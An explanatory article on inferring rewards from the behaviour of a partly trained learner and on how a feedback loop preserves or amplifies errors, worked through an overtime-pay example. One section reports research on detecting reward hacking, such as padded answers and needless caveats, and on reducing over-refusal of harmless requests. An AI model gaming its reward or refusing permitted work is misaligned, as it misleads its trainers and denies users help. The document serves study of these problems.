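# Inferring Objectives from a Learner's Own Feedback-Shaped Behaviour

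## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and where the circle closes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers write the goal as a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to better actions. Most IRL methods assume that the behaviour comes from an expert. A different problem arises when it comes from a learner, an agent or model still in training, whose behaviour is partly shaped by a fallible trainer's feedback. Using the inferred reward to train the same learner further makes the process circular and can reward the learner for repeating its own mistakes.

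Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, built a circle of this kind from ordinary language models. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers each and kept a copy of each model from the halfway point. The reward for each token (a word or part of a word) was the difference between the log-probabilities that the finished model and the halfway copy gave it. The models wrote new answers to the same prompts, which were scored with this reward, and the scores were used to train the models further. This stage used no new examples or human judgements. With GPT-4o as the judge, the retrained models won 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons with the versions they had started from.

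The paper illustrates the method with a pay calculation. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, so she should get $460 for working 45 hours. A doctored version of the solution changes the overtime multiplier to 2.2, which makes the total $510, and the reward dipped at the faulty digit. Suppose an assistant halfway through its training answers $460 in 40 per cent of attempts and $510 in the other 60 per cent. An observer, who could be the trainer, an outsider or even the learner itself, wants to infer from these answers what the assistant should be aiming at.

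### From policy to reward

A policy gives the probability that an agent will choose each action in each state. In the pay sum, the state can be the text so far and the action the next token. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, in this case one complete answer, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Many applications discount later rewards, so the return becomes $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ below 1. Language-model training usually drops the discount and, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, often treats the entire answer as one action with one reward. On that view, the assistant's policy for this question is just the 40–60 split.

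Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy with a high expected return. In IRL, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) formulates it, the observer instead sees a policy that came from an unknown reward function and must find a reward function as similar as possible to that one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the formal problem in 2000, argued for inferring the reward rather than copying the behaviour because a reward is often a far more compact description of behaviour than a policy (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A reward can also guide an agent through situations that no demonstration covered.

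The observer needs some assumption about how rewards turn into actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) describes the classical assumption that the demonstrator is an expert whose policy is optimal or nearly so. An optimal policy puts probability only on the best actions. An observer who applies this assumption strictly to the half-trained assistant, and sees it answer both 460 and 510, must therefore wrongly conclude that the two answers are equally good.

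### The Boltzmann model of noisy choice

A common repair is to assume that the agent usually picks good actions but sometimes slips, and that costly slips are rarer than cheap ones. The Boltzmann model puts this into a formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\tau\right)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of noise in the agent's choices. The agent almost always takes the best action when $\tau$ is near zero and chooses at random when $\tau$ is very high.

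To infer values from behaviour, the observer runs the formula in reverse. For any two actions, the gap in value equals $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the assistant had given the right answer, 460, in 73 per cent of attempts, an observer with $\tau = 1$ would have inferred that it valued the right answer 1 unit above the wrong one. With the actual figure of 40 per cent, the gap is $\log(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.41, so the observer concludes that the assistant is aiming for the wrong total.

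More data won't help, since a thousand further answers in the same proportions only make the observer more confident in the same conclusion. The model assumes that mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward, but a learner that doesn't yet understand overtime pay keeps repeating the same serious mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue more generally that people depart from rationality systematically, and that their repeated suboptimal actions mislead an inference that expects random noise.

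Learners have one advantage over experts as a source of data. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who passes through dangerous situations that an expert would never enter, and so reveals more about which states are good and which to avoid. But they warn that an observer cannot simply run standard IRL on an agent whose policy is still changing.

### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

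Trainers of language models mostly take another route to a reward. They show a judge two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model then links these choices to a reward $r$. The probability that the judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

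where $x$ is the prompt. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options at a temperature of 1. Only differences count, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, engineers train a network to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. The network, known as a reward model, then stands in for the judge on answers the judge has never read.

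Lambert notes that reward modelling and IRL share the same high-level problem, although researchers tend to treat them as separate fields. The main difference is that in IRL the observer interprets the learner's actions, while in preference learning the observer interprets the trainer's judgements of the learner's outputs. Suppose the trainer redoes the pay sum and prefers 460, the correct answer, to 510 nine times in ten. The fitted reward gap is $\log 9$, about 2.2 in favour of 460, even though the learner usually gets the sum wrong. If the trainer glances at the layout and never checks the arithmetic, the preferences will split evenly and the gap will be zero.

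### Training on the recovered reward

Once the observer has a recovered reward, the obvious next move is to train the policy to maximise it. The reward is only an estimate, though, and a policy that chases it without restraint can end up exploiting its errors. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

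$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the new policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

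This problem has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026) derives in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, differentiate with respect to the probability of each answer, and set the result to zero:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

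with $Z(x)$ as the constant that makes the probabilities add up. The objective is strictly concave, so no other policy does equally well.

Training multiplies the old odds between two answers by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the reward gap between them. If the recovered reward puts 460 ahead of 510 by 1 unit, the assistant's share of right answers rises from 40 to 64 per cent with $\beta = 1$, and to 83 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$. If the gap is zero, the share stays at 40 per cent.

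*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential term as the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training, however high its reward. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution.

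The formula can also be solved for the reward, which equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ up to a constant for each prompt. Anyone with access to a policy before and after training can therefore compute a reward that would account for the change. The reward in *Beyond Imitation* has exactly this form, with $\beta$ at 1 and the halfway copy as the reference, although Li and colleagues derive it by proving that ordinary training on demonstrations is equivalent to a form of IRL.

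The choice of reference strongly affects win rates. Removing the halfway copy and rewarding the finished model's log-probability alone reduced them to between 40 and 51 per cent. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total, and training on that reward favours short answers.

*LC-ERD* (2026) does without the comparison. It treats a language model's raw scores for each possible next token as the $Q$-values of a Boltzmann chooser and recovers a reward from them, again for self-improvement. The derivation treats the model's training text as expert demonstrations, so it implicitly brings back the old assumption of an expert.

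### The loop and its weak points

Put together, these pieces make a loop of four steps.

1. The policy produces data. The assistant answers the pay question many times. If the answers come from the current version of the learner, they are on-policy data. They need not be: *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the policy behind the compared answers can differ from the reference policy in the later training.
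2. Someone judges or interprets the data. A trainer compares 460 with 510, or an observer treats the assistant's answers as choices.
3. The observer fits a reward function to those judgements or choices.
4. Reinforcement learning, or some substitute for it, trains the policy on the recovered reward. The new policy then produces the next batch of data.

The learner's mistakes enter at step one. If the observer treats answers as choices, a frequent mistake looks like a goal, as with the −0.41 above. Preference learning is less exposed to this problem because the trainer can reject answers the learner gives often. But the trainer can compare only the answers the learner produces, so if an assistant never writes 460, the trainer can't prefer it.

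The trainer's blind spots enter at step two. The trainer has an intended objective (correct pay), but the learner receives only a feedback signal, the labels and rewards the trainer gives. A blind spot is a difference that matters to the intended objective but that the feedback leaves out or attributes to the wrong cause. The trainer who skims the layout misses the arithmetic. Another might prefer 510 because they take the larger total as a sign that the assistant remembered the overtime. In that case the reward model can fit the judgements perfectly and still favour the wrong total.

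At step three, the observer may have the wrong model of the learner. In Skalse's formal version, $g$ is the process that turns the true reward $R^*$ into behaviour, and $f$ is the process the observer assumes. The observer infers a reward $\hat R$ such that $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$, which reproduces the behaviour exactly but may be far from $R^*$. Mindermann and Armstrong split the agent into a reward and a "planner" that turns rewards into actions, and stress that the observer sees neither. An observer who knew that the assistant misreads "1.2 times" could discount the 60 per cent of wrong answers. Without that knowledge, the same 60 per cent may reflect a mistake in the learner's planner, an aim it has picked up, or an earlier round in which a trainer rewarded the larger total. How far behaviour alone can separate these explanations is a separate question.

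### Reading a reward off, and training on it

An observer can also stop after step three, for example an auditor who only wants to know what a finished model is pursuing. A mistake then produces a false description but doesn't change the model. If the recovered reward is used in step four, the same mistake changes the policy and therefore the data for the next round. Repeated rounds are not unusual. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training.

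In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known reward to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then treated the trained models' outputs as expert demonstrations and recovered a reward by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The recovered reward worked well as a description, separating toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. However, they had paired non-toxic outputs from each trained model with toxic ones from its untrained counterpart, so the choice of pairs already relied on a good deal of knowledge about the objective.

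They next trained language models on the recovered rewards. Before any feedback training, the smaller model had a 12.4 per cent probability of producing toxic output on a standard set of prompts. Training on the original reward reduced this to 6.7 per cent and training on the recovered one to 6.2, a difference well within the spread between runs. When the demonstrations came from a model whose first round of feedback training had gone badly, the recovered reward no longer distinguished toxic from non-toxic text, and training on it raised the probability to 16.5 per cent, higher than with no feedback training. The larger model ended up where it had begun, at about 23.6 per cent.

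Li and colleagues give a bound on this kind of damage. If training raises the return under the recovered reward by $m$, the return under the true reward rises by at least $m - 2H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's reward. The bound is weaker for longer answers. At 200 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token can cancel a gain of 4. The "true" reward in their proof is also the one that explains the demonstrations, so the bound offers no protection if the demonstrations are wrong about Eliza's overtime.

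## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and an inference method returns one of them. Watching the learner for longer doesn't help if all the candidates predict the same actions. Researchers then call the reward partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined about the reward for the most common kinds of data. Their results assume unlimited data and an observer who knows how the reward produces behaviour. An observer of a half-trained learner has neither, so the results describe a best case.

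### Many rewards for one policy

The standard example is potential shaping. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with zero for states where the task ends. Then change the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Under potential-based shaping, the agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it on leaving. Over a whole trajectory these amounts cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

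Suppose the assistant works out Eliza's pay by first writing a line for the overtime (the right figure is $60, the wrong one $110) and then the total, and there is no discounting. One possible reward gives 1 point for a right total and nothing otherwise. Shaping it with a potential of 1 just after a correct overtime line and 0 in all other states produces a reward that gives 1 point for the correct overtime line, nothing for a right total after it, and −1 for a wrong total after it. Every complete answer still earns the same number of points. The original reward seems to be for the result and the shaped one for the working, but an observer could not tell which the trainer had used from any number of answers. If the observer treats the whole answer as a single action, shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, and this particular ambiguity goes away.

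How much else remains undetermined depends on the data. From an optimal policy, the observer learns only which actions are best. If an assistant always writes 460, the reward for 460 could be higher than for the alternatives by a hundredth of a point or by a thousand points. If the learner is a Boltzmann chooser of known temperature, the observer can also work out the size of these gaps from how often it makes mistakes. The observer still cannot identify shaping. Nor can they tell how the reward varies between the possible outcomes of one action, because only the average affects the choice.

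Comparisons of complete trajectories leave a similar amount of ambiguity about the reward if the judge's errors follow the Boltzmann formula. An observer then learns more from a judge who sometimes errs than from one who never does. When the judge preferred 460 nine times in ten, the observer could infer a gap of 2.2, but if the judge prefers it every time, the observer learns only that 460 ranks higher, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

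By their test, ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data would give the same result in the intended use. If someone wants to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, nearly every source of data passes. The exception is a judge who never errs, because knowing the order of three outcomes doesn't settle whether the middle one is better than a coin toss between the other two. An auditor needs more from the data. To find out whether the assistant values correct working or only a correct total, the auditor must distinguish between the two rewards in the pay example, even though they lead to the same policy.

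An inferred reward can also fail in a new environment. Suppose an engineer infers a reward in a simulator and uses it to train a real robot, but some actions have slightly different consequences in the real world. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for those actions, the inferred reward can take any average value and still fit the simulator data perfectly. This result requires a reward that depends on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. Otherwise, the inferred reward can be wrong in fewer ways.

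States that the agent doesn't visit cause similar trouble. An observer of an optimal policy learns very little about them, except that the agent had no reason to go there. Training on the recovered reward can lead the learner into those states.

### Watching the same agent in more tasks

An observer can learn more about a reward by collecting more varied evidence. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split a person's reward into a hidden part that stays the same in every task and a known part that depends on the task. A driver, for instance, cares about courtesy on every trip but about parking only when there is a space to park in. Two hidden rewards lead to the same behaviour in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. So in principle, observing enough tasks can identify the hidden reward up to that constant.

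An observer who can choose the tasks needs only a few to estimate a person's reward closely. In each task, the person can either stay in a state or move to a reference state worth zero. The person stays if the state's hidden value plus the task's own reward is above zero. Suppose the hidden value is 0.3 and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With a task reward of zero the person stays, so the value is positive. With −0.5 the person leaves, so the value is below 0.5. With −0.25 the person stays, so the value is between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten such tasks leave an interval about 0.002 wide. The observer can run this search for every state at once, so a larger environment doesn't need more demonstrations.

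The problem is harder when the observer cannot choose the tasks. The observer proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one whenever the proposal falls short by more than a set tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a reward with $d$ unknown parameters, Amin and colleagues give a method that makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ such mistakes, and they prove that no method can guarantee fewer than the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the same task keeps coming up, the reward stays ambiguous, but the observer needs only to copy the first demonstration.

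This method is limited for a half-trained learner because it assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and that the trainer notices when a proposed policy falls short. Amin and colleagues argue that a shortfall the trainer doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That is convenient for the proof, but it leaves the trainer's blind spots out of the analysis.

### Pursuing one goal badly or another one well

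Mindermann and Armstrong show that an observer who doesn't assume the agent is competent can infer almost nothing about its reward from its behaviour. In their model, the planner $p$ contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer sees a policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner and a reward $R$ with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward is part of such a pair, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward.

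To apply this to the half-trained assistant, suppose it always gives its more frequent answer, $510. All of the following pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward | What the assistant would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "1.2 times" as "2.2 times", but is otherwise competent | Correct pay | Trying for the right total and getting the sum wrong |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the assistant in fact writes, 0 for anything else | Trying for $510 and succeeding |
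| Indifferent: writes $510 under any reward | Zero everywhere | Pursuing nothing |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the assistant in fact writes, 0 for anything else | Trying to avoid $510 and always failing |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the greedy, indifferent and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, because they just copy the behaviour into the planner or the reward. Nothing in the behaviour justifies an observer's strong preference for the misreading.

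Unlike the earlier ambiguities, this problem doesn't get easier with more tasks. Suppose the assistant is given a sum with overtime at 1.5 times the normal rate, and it uses 2.5. The observer can now make either explanation more exact. The assistant may be misreading the multiplier by adding one to it, or it may want workers to get an extra hour's basic pay for each hour of overtime. Further sums would refine both explanations without showing which is right.

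A better test might be to point out the misreading and see whether the assistant corrects itself, which is roughly how people tell a slip from an intention. A correction is evidence of a misreading only if the observer assumes that an assistant with the wrong aim would have ignored the hint. A greedy planner whose reward is higher for $460 after a hint and for $510 without one would behave the same way.

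Mindermann and Armstrong show that Occam's razor doesn't rule out these degenerate pairs of planner and reward. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes a pair that fits the policy can generate the policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy. The degenerate pairs are only a few instructions longer than the policy, which puts them among the simplest that fit. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

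A sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it appears, and settle many questions on which people disagree, such as what counts as rational. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked. They conjecture that a sensible pair is longer but don't prove it, since a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would nearly solve the problem. Their proof for the degenerate pairs also assumes a reasonable programming language, because the correct pair could have the shortest description in a language built for that purpose.

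For any policy an observer adopts, some reward that fits the evidence would make that policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions they can't have learned from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. An observer of the pay assistant might assume that no trainer wants an assistant to overpay overtime. This assumption is external evidence because it comes from knowledge of the trainer, not from the assistant's answers. It would lead the observer to the right total, but it would give a false account of the assistant if a careless trainer had rewarded the larger figure.

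In one respect, the theorem is less of a problem for machines than for people, because engineers often know how they trained a model, and this knowledge makes some planners far more plausible than others. An observer with several versions from the same training run can also study how the behaviour changed, which requires different methods.

### Small errors in the model of the learner

In practice, most methods fix the planner in advance and rely on it being close enough. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum, show how this can fail. Alice has nine days to write a paper, which takes 1 unit of effort, and an observer wants to know how much she values having it done. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, but Alice leaves it until the last. After six days, an observer who assumes noisy rationality is very confident that she doesn't care about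 the paper. When she finally writes it, the estimate only returns to roughly where it started, because the model treats the whole episode as noise. An observer who allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Their other examples are closer to the case of a half-trained learner. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes this person knew the opening hours would naturally conclude that they wanted a walk. Similarly, an observer who wrongly thinks an agent can do something may conclude that the agent prefers not to do it. For example, an assistant that has never learned to multiply by 1.2 would seem to prefer not to give the right total.

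Predicting behaviour accurately does little to ensure that a model has the right reward. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a dull task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys dull tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model with the correct goal but a few small errors about how the person plans can easily be less accurate. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that an observer might concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, but the observer would need some idea of which predictions those are.

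Skalse studies the same problem mathematically for the usual models of behaviour, including optimal and Boltzmann agents. These models tolerate some kinds of error, but even a mild error in the discount factor, or in the observer's beliefs about the effects of actions, can produce a very large error in the recovered reward.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can badly misjudge a reward. If an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ is indifferent between 1 unit of reward now and a larger reward 100 steps later, the later reward is worth about 2.7 units, but an observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.95$ will infer about 169. Language models mostly avoid this problem because their training usually has no discount. Their actions are also easy to model, since each one just adds a token to the text, but once a model browses the web or runs programs, the observer has to predict what the outside world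 will do.

How much a false reward matters depends on the purpose. Skalse points out that it is acceptable to an engineer who only wants to imitate the demonstrator, as long as it helps the imitation, but not to someone who wants to know the demonstrator's real intentions. A 2021 experiment by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse cites, confirmed that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Learning that model from data has proved difficult, and Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical problems when they tried it in 2019.

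### When the agent is its own observer

An agent could also run this kind of inference on itself. One suggestion is to do this when the agent's goal stops making sense as it learns more about the world. For example, a machine built to collect diamonds might start with a picture of the world from ancient Greek science, then learn quantum physics and find that nothing in the new picture quite matches its old idea of a diamond. It could look for a goal, stated in the new terms, that would explain its past actions. At the least, it should then behave in familiar situations much as it did before.

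The machine's past mistakes followed from its old beliefs, so it needs a good model of those beliefs to tell which actions served the goal and which were errors. The difficulty shifts from inferring the goal to modelling the beliefs. The pay assistant would have the same problem if it reviewed a log of its own answers without a record of how it had misread the multiplier.

### Rewards recovered from trained language models

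Language models are useful for testing these methods because researchers can train a model on a known reward, hide that reward from the method, and measure how much of it the method recovers. Joselowitz and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024. They left the base model unchanged and trained one linear layer on top of its internal representation to score non-toxic sentences higher than toxic ones. The penalty for ranking a pair incorrectly was twice the credit for ranking a pair correctly by the same margin.

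The inference ran for 60 passes over the data and produced 60 different reward functions. Eight of those that Joselowitz and colleagues examined classified sentences about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some scored harmless sentences highly, and others penalised toxic ones heavily. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, since a practitioner can pick whichever version suits the task. But nothing in the model's behaviour favours one version over another, so the practitioner needs some other reason for the choice. The size of the scores also matters once the reward is used in training again, because multiplying the gaps between scores by five affects the policy as much as dividing $\beta$ by five.

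*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that recovers far more detail. For each prompt, the method takes one answer from a model trained on human-feedback rewards and, by default, four from the same model before that training. A separate network learns to score the trained model's answer highest. If the trained policy has the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$ from the previous section, the optimal scoring function is $r/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. The sum $Z$ cancels, so the method doesn't have to compute it.

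They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using five existing reward models as the hidden reward. The rank correlation between the hidden and recovered rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairwise choices. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these copies to the models trained on the real reward in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no difference. More data helped up to about 50,000 pairs, and a larger network helped up to about 100 million parameters. Gains beyond those points were small.

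The theory helps to explain these good results. Beigi and colleagues treat each answer as one action, which removes most of the ambiguity that reward shaping causes. They also know how the model was trained and have a copy from before the training, so they don't have to guess at the planner. An outsider with only the finished model would find it much harder to infer the reward.

They mainly wanted to find reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature raises or lowers the recovered reward by a known amount, so they could look for features that contributed unusually strongly on known examples of hacking. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, which covered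 wordy elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. Scores built from these features separated hacked from normal answers with a value of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original reward and simple rules of thumb scored 0.58 to 0.79.

Subtracting the suspect features and retraining also worked. In one test, the model refused 8.2 per cent of harmless requests, down from 23.4 per cent, and 91.2 per cent of harmful ones, up from 89.8 per cent. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that someone must already have some idea of what the hacking looks like.

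### When the language model itself serves as the reward

Some methods compute the reward from the language model's own probabilities, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, instead of using a separate network. This is called an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model has an extra layer that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

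In one experiment, the prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to favour agreement. Both kinds of model learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models got about 2 per cent right. That is much worse than guessing, so the implicit models usually ranked disagreement above agreement when the wording was new.

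This happens because making one word more likely at some point in an answer makes the other words that could have stood there less likely, including words with the same meaning. An explicit model works from the internal representation, where sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Razin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case with one-word answers and fixed representations, that an implicit model does no better than chance on words that didn't appear in training.

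They rule out a more familiar explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle whose solution is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99 per cent of the time but did not write a single correct route.

The gap is smaller in ordinary use, and explicit models aren't always better. After training on general chat preferences, explicit models ranked 75 per cent of similar test pairs correctly and implicit models 65 per cent. When the answers were paraphrased or translated, the figures were 67 and 60 per cent. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit models did better, ranking 72 per cent correctly against 62.

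A reward that an observer infers from a model's probabilities may partly reflect the model's phrasing. It might give a high score to "Eliza earns $460" but not to "her pay comes to $460". The token rewards in *Beyond Imitation* have this implicit form, as do those in some kinds of self-distillation. But the models in *Beyond Imitation* learned from example answers, whereas Razin and colleagues trained on preference pairs, so the weakness may not carry over to the same degree. Beigi and colleagues use a separate network with its own scoring layer, which should make their reward less sensitive to wording, although they don't test it on paraphrases.

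### Perfect recovery returns the feedback signal

Suppose the observer has unlimited data, the right model of the learner, and a copy of the learner from before training, and suppose training has reached its exact solution. The observer then recovers the reward used in training. If that reward differs from the intended objective, so does the recovered reward.

In the pay assistant example, the trainer who looks only at the layout leaves the assistant's answers split 40–60, as they were before training. The observer finds no change in the odds and correctly infers a reward gap of zero. The trainer never expressed a view about the arithmetic, so there is none for the observer to recover.

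Suppose the trainer who reads a larger total as a good sign prefers $510 to $460 nine times in ten. The fitted reward is then lower for $460, the right answer, by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. With $\beta = 1$, training divides the odds of a right answer by nine, and its share falls from 40 to 7 per cent. An observer who compares the odds before and after training recovers this gap exactly, which would count as a complete success by the standard of the experiments above, even though the reward favours the wrong total.

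An observer without the earlier copy would do slightly worse. From the final 7 per cent alone, the observer would estimate the gap at about 2.6. Of this, 2.2 comes from the trainer and 0.4 from the assistant's habit before training, but the observer cannot separate the two.

One apparent exception to this limit drew on knowledge from outside the trained model's behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues recovered rewards that were slightly better at recognising toxic sentences than the reward they had used for training, but they had chosen their training pairs using existing knowledge about toxicity. Beigi and colleagues also needed outside knowledge. Their recovered reward included the bonus for padded answers because the original did, and they could identify that bonus as a fault only because someone had already labelled examples of it.

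## When the loop preserves, amplifies or corrects an error

The previous sections followed a reward around the loop once. Over many rounds, the pay assistant's error rate could stay at 60 per cent, grow or shrink. A toy version of the loop with only two possible answers can produce all three outcomes. Which one occurs depends largely on the reference policy and on whether any evidence comes from outside the loop.

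### Two answers, round by round

Let A be the right answer, 460, and B the wrong one, 510. If the learner gives A with probability $p$, its log-odds are $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is zero at 50 per cent and −0.405 at 40 per cent. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice at temperature $\tau$ recovers a reward gap of $\tau L$ in favour of A. Training on that reward adds the gap, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds of the reference policy:

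$$L_{\text{next}} = L_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\tau L}{\beta}$$

Suppose that $\beta = \tau$ and that every round starts afresh from a uniform reference, which gives both answers equally often. Then $L_{\text{ref}}$ is zero and the new log-odds equal the old ones, so an assistant that was right 40 per cent of the time is still right 40 per cent of the time after a hundred rounds.

This depends on an exact match between $\beta$ and $\tau$. If $\beta$ is twice $\tau$, the log-odds halve each round, so the assistant moves towards 50 per cent from either side. An assistant that starts at 40 per cent rises to 45 and then 47, which looks like correction, but one that starts at 60 per cent falls to 55 and then 53. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\tau$, the log-odds grow in magnitude instead.

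Now suppose that training continues from the current policy, which also serves as the reference. The learner's existing preference then counts twice, once in the reference and once in the reward that the observer inferred from it. When $\beta = \tau$, each round doubles the log-odds and so squares the odds. Over three rounds, the assistant's share of right answers falls from 40 per cent to 31, 16 and then 4. Under the same procedure, an assistant that starts at 60 per cent rises to 69, 84 and then 96. In general, each round multiplies the log-odds by $1 + \tau/\beta$, so a heavier penalty slows the process but doesn't reverse it.

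The trainer can also add external evidence, for example by checking the arithmetic. Let this evidence add $\lambda$ to the reward gap in favour of A in every round. With $\tau = \beta = 1$, the continuing loop becomes

$$L_{\text{next}} = 2L + \lambda, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad L_{\text{next}} + \lambda = 2\,(L + \lambda)$$

The second form shows that the distance from the point $L = -\lambda$ doubles each round, so that point is an unstable threshold. A learner moves towards the right answer if it starts above the threshold and towards the wrong one if it starts below. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the threshold is at 38 per cent, just below where the assistant starts. With $\lambda = 0.3$ it is at 43 per cent, just above that starting point.

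| Share of right answers (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start each round, no evidence | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Continuing, no evidence | 40 | 31 | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |
| Continuing, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 40 | 37 | 33 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Continuing, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 40 | 42 | 47 | 56 | 73 | 93 |

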